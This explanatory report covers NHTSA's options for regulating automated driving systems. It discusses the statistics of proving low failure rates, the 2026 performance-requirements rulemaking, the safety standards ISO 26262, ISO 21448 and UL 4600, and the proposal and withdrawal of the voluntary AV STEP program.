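If a car has the same probability *p* of failing each trial of a test, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound, and when it is small, it is approximately 3/*n*.

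After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. A 1% failure rate could be terrible for a common situation. If each of 10,000 cars met such a pedestrian once a week, that rate would mean about 100 failures a week. To show a rate below 0.1%, NHTSA would need 3,000 clean runs. Ten clean runs would show very little, since a car that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

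The same formula applies to deaths per mile. About 1.2 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS has a lower rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. If the human rate fell to 1.1, the company would need about 273 million. A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, the most Zoox's exemption allows in a year, would take two years to drive 250 million miles if each vehicle covered 50,000 miles a year.

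Even software twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the company would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The trials must be independent and resemble real driving. Repeating one run 300 times on the same track reveals little about other streets.
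- The failure rate must stay the same. If a company changes its software every month, miles driven with older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.
- Each death counts as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people.
- The human average includes drunk drivers, old cars, rural roads and bad weather. A robotaxi that drives only in a city in good weather needs a comparison with people who drive in similar conditions.

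Less serious crashes can provide evidence sooner because they are more common. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would show a lower rate. But the causes of minor crashes may differ from those of fatal ones, so a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low death rate. Near-miss metrics such as MPrISM have the same weakness until someone shows that they predict serious crashes.

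Simulation can supply the missing trials, but the simulated runs may all contain the same error about how pedestrians behave. NHTSA is also researching trip recorders that would measure what happened around a vehicle independently of its own sensors. These would help reveal cases in which the ADS did not detect a danger and so did not report it.

### The rulemaking that began in 2026

In February 2026, NHTSA gave notice of a public meeting on automated vehicles and asked for views on possible guidance, but did not mention a driving standard (NHTSA, 2026). On 10 March, the day of the meeting, the agency announced that it would develop performance requirements for ADS. It expects this work to lead to one or more FMVSS.

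The federal regulatory agenda lists the plan as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". NHTSA intends to identify behavioral competencies (driving abilities such as yielding to a pedestrian) and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would account for how a company plans to use its vehicles and where the ADS would be the sole driver. The agency also wants a uniform approach because companies now face a "patchwork" of state laws.

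For each competency, NHTSA plans to identify metrics that predict safety and metrics that track it once the cars are on the road. For example, the agency might compare how often a car model yields to dummies on a track with how often it hits pedestrians on the road. This could address the fear of choosing the wrong metric, since NHTSA would have reason to change a test if the cars that did well on it were no safer in traffic than those that did poorly.

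NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished in July that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That is possible for a test with a clear pass mark, but the result of a single run may still depend partly on chance. If NHTSA required ten passes out of ten, a car that fails 1% of the time would have roughly a 10% chance of failing the test. NHTSA could allow some failures, much as the hot-brake test requires only one good stop out of two, but it would then have to defend a standard that lets a car hit a dummy pedestrian and still pass.

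The article linked the plan to several recent incidents. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. They also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison called on companies to keep their cars from getting in the way at emergency scenes, where responders do not bring extra people to move them. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation as saying that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

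Some of these situations would be much easier to test than others. A stopped school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm gives a clear signal, and an engineer can record whether the car stops. A fire scene is harder to test because a hose may lie across the road while one person waves the car forward and another waves it back. NHTSA could write a repeatable test for a particular gesture or obstacle, but passing it would not show that the car can handle the whole scene.

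The agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, with no legal deadline. Officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would give NHTSA about 27 months to get from the advance notice to a final rule. The occupant-protection rule took two years from proposal to final rule, even though most of its tests already existed.

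## Overseeing how the software is developed and operated

NHTSA could supplement driving tests by examining how a company makes its software safe: how engineers look for dangers, what they do about them, and how they would discover any they missed. These are the process measures in the 2020 notice. However, a company can follow a careful process and still build a car that drives badly.

### Three standards and one hazard

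NHTSA discussed three voluntary industry standards. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers danger from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose connection or a programming error. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and rate each one by how serious the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. The rating determines how much design and analysis work the company must do.

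ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when every component is working as designed. A sensor may perform poorly in some weather, the designers may have overlooked a situation, or people may misuse the system in a foreseeable way. The version NHTSA described in 2020 was mainly for driver assistance, and SAE International thought higher levels of automation might need additional measures.

The standards organization UL published UL 4600 in April 2020, primarily for automated driving. The standard centers on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, the company sets out its safety goals, explains why it believes the system meets them, and supplies the evidence.

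Suppose a robotaxi fails to brake for a pedestrian crossing the street at sunset. Under ISO 26262, engineers would look for faults that could cause this. For example, the front camera might freeze and keep sending the software a picture of an empty street. The hazard would get a very high rating because the pedestrian could die, the car meets pedestrians all day, and nobody on board can take over. The company might have to show that the car detects the frozen picture almost at once and can stop safely using its other sensors.

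ISO 21448 would apply if the camera was working properly but the sun was shining straight into it. The engineers would have to recognize low sun as a problem and measure how much it affects the camera. They could then add a sensor that does not depend on daylight, or keep the car off the road at that time of day.

Under UL 4600, the company would have to argue that the car as a whole is safe enough around pedestrians at sunset. Suppose its goal is to fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it runs 2,000 of these on a track and 28,000 in simulation, the track trials alone would support only an upper limit of about 15 failures in 10,000. Its claim therefore depends heavily on whether simulated glare resembles real glare. In a good safety case, the company states this assumption and gives evidence for it, so a reviewer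 who doubts the simulation knows which part of the argument to challenge.

### From voluntary statements to binding rules

NHTSA's 2020 notice set out several ways to use such measures. Under the mildest, which was already in place, the agency encouraged companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment describing how they dealt with 12 aspects of safety. By June 2020, 23 companies had done so. They could explain their approach without revealing trade secrets, but they could also leave out anything unflattering.

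NHTSA could also issue guidance encouraging companies to write safety cases and perhaps show them to the agency or the public. It can write and update guidance faster than an FMVSS because guidance does not have to meet the same legal criteria, but companies are free to ignore it. Consumer ratings would put commercial pressure on companies, though NHTSA discussed them mainly as a way to use driving tests.

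A stronger option was to require disclosure, as NHTSA had already done for companies, including Nuro, that needed permission to use noncompliant vehicles. Some importers of test vehicles had to report near misses and unexpected lane departures. The strongest option was a binding FMVSS. The agency thought it would probably have to regulate automated driving eventually, but expected to rely on guidance and its enforcement powers for the foreseeable future.

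### Whether a process requirement can be an FMVSS

The Vehicle Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. NHTSA takes this to mean that an FMVSS must identify an aspect of performance and set a threshold that separates compliant products from noncompliant ones. A rule requiring engineers to review hazards every month would regulate the vehicle's performance only indirectly, through the company's conduct.

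The objectivity requirement is a further obstacle. NHTSA could meet it with a process rule that has an inspector check that a safety case exists, that it covers every topic on a list, and that a responsible engineer has signed it. A second inspector would reach the same result, but a long and badly reasoned document would pass. Requiring a convincing argument would be more useful, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

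NHTSA left the question open. It acknowledged that a traditional FMVSS might not suit some aspects of perception, planning and control. It also asked whether a manufacturer might comply through "novel demonstrations" of safety instead of the usual tests, and what legal authority would allow this.

The agency has stronger legal authority when it grants exemptions, because the Act lets it do so on terms it considers appropriate. It can therefore require a company to explain its safety work in return for permission to use a noncompliant vehicle. NHTSA tried to build a national program partly on this power.

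### AV STEP

On 15 January 2025, NHTSA published a proposed rule, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP. The program would have been voluntary and open to vehicles that needed an exemption as well as those that could already operate legally. NHTSA hoped it would help supply the data and methods still needed for a driving standard.

The program had two steps. Step 1 was for vehicles that relied on a trained person, on board or remote, to supervise the software continuously and take over when necessary. Step 2 was for vehicles that did not. A company could start at either step, but it could not carry members of the public in a Step 1 vehicle. NHTSA took the need for a supervisor as a sign that the software had known limitations or needed more validation.

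Every applicant would have needed a report from an independent assessor on whether the company followed relevant industry standards, whether its safety case was sound, and whether it had suitable policies on matters such as staff training. The assessor would have had to examine nine aspects of the safety case, including how the company identified risks, how it would follow local traffic laws, and whether its simulations and other software tools were accurate. NHTSA did not insist on any particular format for the safety case, such as UL 4600.

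The assessor would also have looked at how the company was run, such as whether managers discouraged employees from reporting problems in order to meet a launch date. The assessor would also have had to estimate how long the company would take to respond to a stranded vehicle. At Step 1, the assessor could consider the supervisor's ability to correct the software, but at Step 2 the software had to operate without that help.

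An assessor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. NHTSA proposed to reject any assessor with a financial stake in the company or a fee that depended on the result. Applicants would have had to disclose other assessments they had started, which would have helped the agency notice if a company had replaced a critical assessor with a more lenient one. NHTSA would have made the final decision itself, and it stressed that admission to the program would not be "an assurance of safety".

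Once admitted, a company would have reported every quarter on:

- the number of miles driven, by zip code and hour of the day
- vehicles that someone had to recover from the road
- minor contact with people, vehicles or objects
- sharp braking and acceleration
- unplanned interruptions to automated driving

The company would have reported crashes and traffic offenses sooner. At Step 2, it would also have reported each time a vehicle brought itself to a safe stop because it could not continue, along with measures of driving performance that an outsider could collect without access to the company's software. NHTSA planned to publish much of this information.

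### Objections from both sides

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, suppliers and technology companies, welcomed the program at first. In a statement of 20 December 2024, it emphasized that the program would remove the cap of 2,500 on purpose-built automated vehicles (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2024). Three months later, it warned in formal comments that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025).

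Some of the Alliance's complaints were about details. A company whose system works on any US highway would have to track every zip code its cars passed through. The Alliance feared that companies would have to report every instance of speeding within five days, although NHTSA had said they would not have to search for such incidents. It also argued that the ban on passengers in supervised vehicles could backfire by leading companies to remove the supervisor sooner. NHTSA could have dealt with most of these complaints by revising the proposal.

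The Alliance objected more fundamentally to outside assessors. It doubted that they would be able to do the job and saw them as a departure from self-certification. It wanted manufacturers to certify their own safety cases, as they certify their own brakes. But NHTSA can check brakes with a published test, and no such test exists for a safety case. An outside assessor would not have a test either, but could give a second opinion without a stake in the launch.

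Safety cases have broad support. According to NHTSA, New York City, the Center for Auto Safety and the developer Waymo all responded to the 2020 notice by urging the agency to collect and review them. Agreeing on their role in a federal program has been harder, because someone has to judge them and NHTSA has to decide whether to require them.

The National Safety Council wanted AV STEP to be mandatory. In comments that Crowell & Moring quote, it said that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. TTD, which represents transport unions, also called for mandatory standards and rigorous oversight. It complained that NHTSA had ignored many recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates crashes.

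The best argument for a mandatory program is that a voluntary one attracts companies that are already careful and misses the rest. But a mandatory program is legally difficult, because NHTSA would have to include the requirement in an FMVSS or find some other authority to require a safety case from a company that needs no exemption.

### Why NHTSA withdrew the program

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on 26 June 2026. It had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving, but concluded from the comments that few companies would take part. Crowell & Moring report that the agency also cited concerns about the independent assessors and disagreement over how the program should fit with state and local rules. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, adds that NHTSA thought its newer initiatives, including an expanded exemption program for research and demonstrations, would serve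 its objectives better.

The agency was probably right that few companies would participate. Waymo, which needs no exemption, would have been volunteering for scrutiny it could avoid. Companies that did need exemptions had less reason to join once NHTSA had made the ordinary process easier. But low participation is a problem only for a voluntary program, and it does not show that reviewing safety cases is a bad idea. NHTSA included safety cases among the topics of a November 2025 workshop.

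### What NHTSA relies on now

For vehicles that meet every FMVSS, NHTSA relies mainly on defect investigations, recalls and crash reports. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or advanced driver assistance. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from news reports or the police. In April 2025, it narrowed the order to exclude crashes that seldom needed follow-up and to stop several companies from having to report the same crash. It is now drafting a rule to add the reporting requirements to its regulations.

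The order has had results. NHTSA says that its contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 helped lead to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But a robotaxi that often brakes late for pedestrians at sunset may not appear in the crash reports if it has not yet hit one. AV STEP's quarterly figures on sharp braking might have revealed the problem. The Alliance replies that a count of such events does not show whether the car caused the danger or responded well to someone else's mistake, so NHTSA would still have had to investigate.

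The agency has more control over exempt vehicles, because it can change the authorizations under which companies such as Zoox operate. It can let the vehicles drive in more places, for example, or restrict them after a safety problem. Adjustable terms suit frequently changing software better than a single set of terms for the life of the vehicle.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on interim guidance for companies seeking exemptions for commercial use. The guidance explains how the agency reviews applications and what information would help, and it has a separate section on vehicles with an automated driving system. NHTSA hopes it will reduce the long exchanges that have delayed earlier applications. But the guidance is only advice to applicants. A company could also avoid the review by fitting a steering wheel and pedals and meeting the other standards, even if it used the same software.

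### What cities want

In its comments on AV STEP, the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) had asked for strong local oversight and more transparency, as it explained in *Cities deserve a say in AV STEP autonomous vehicle regulations*. In its response to the 2026 guidance, summarized in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO drew on its members' experience with robotaxis. It asked NHTSA to address first responders' inability to move vehicles quickly from emergency scenes and to set out what it expects of remote assistance.

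Cities have a strong case for being involved, because their staff have to deal with robotaxis that block fire engines. Carmakers reply that different rules in each state and city make it harder to deploy the same vehicle across the country. The Alliance wanted federal rules to override state rules on vehicle design and performance, while leaving traffic law, registration and licensing to the states. AV STEP would have left all state and local rules in force.

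A national requirement for clearing stranded vehicles could give cities faster help and companies a single rule to follow. Cities and companies would find it harder to agree on who may stop a service that a city considers unsafe but NHTSA does not.

### Congress and the United Nations

Congress could settle the legal question by requiring safety cases directly, so that NHTSA would not have to fit them into the current definition of an FMVSS. Congress could also specify who must review the cases and whether the public may read them. Several bills on automated vehicles were pending in June 2026, according to Covington.

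Other governments are further along. On 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a UN global technical regulation on automated driving, which was adopted together with a matching UN Regulation. The draft NHTSA published for comment in January required manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a valid safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The vote does not change what manufacturers must do in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule. Until then, a company may have to prepare a safety case to sell a vehicle abroad without having to show it to NHTSA.
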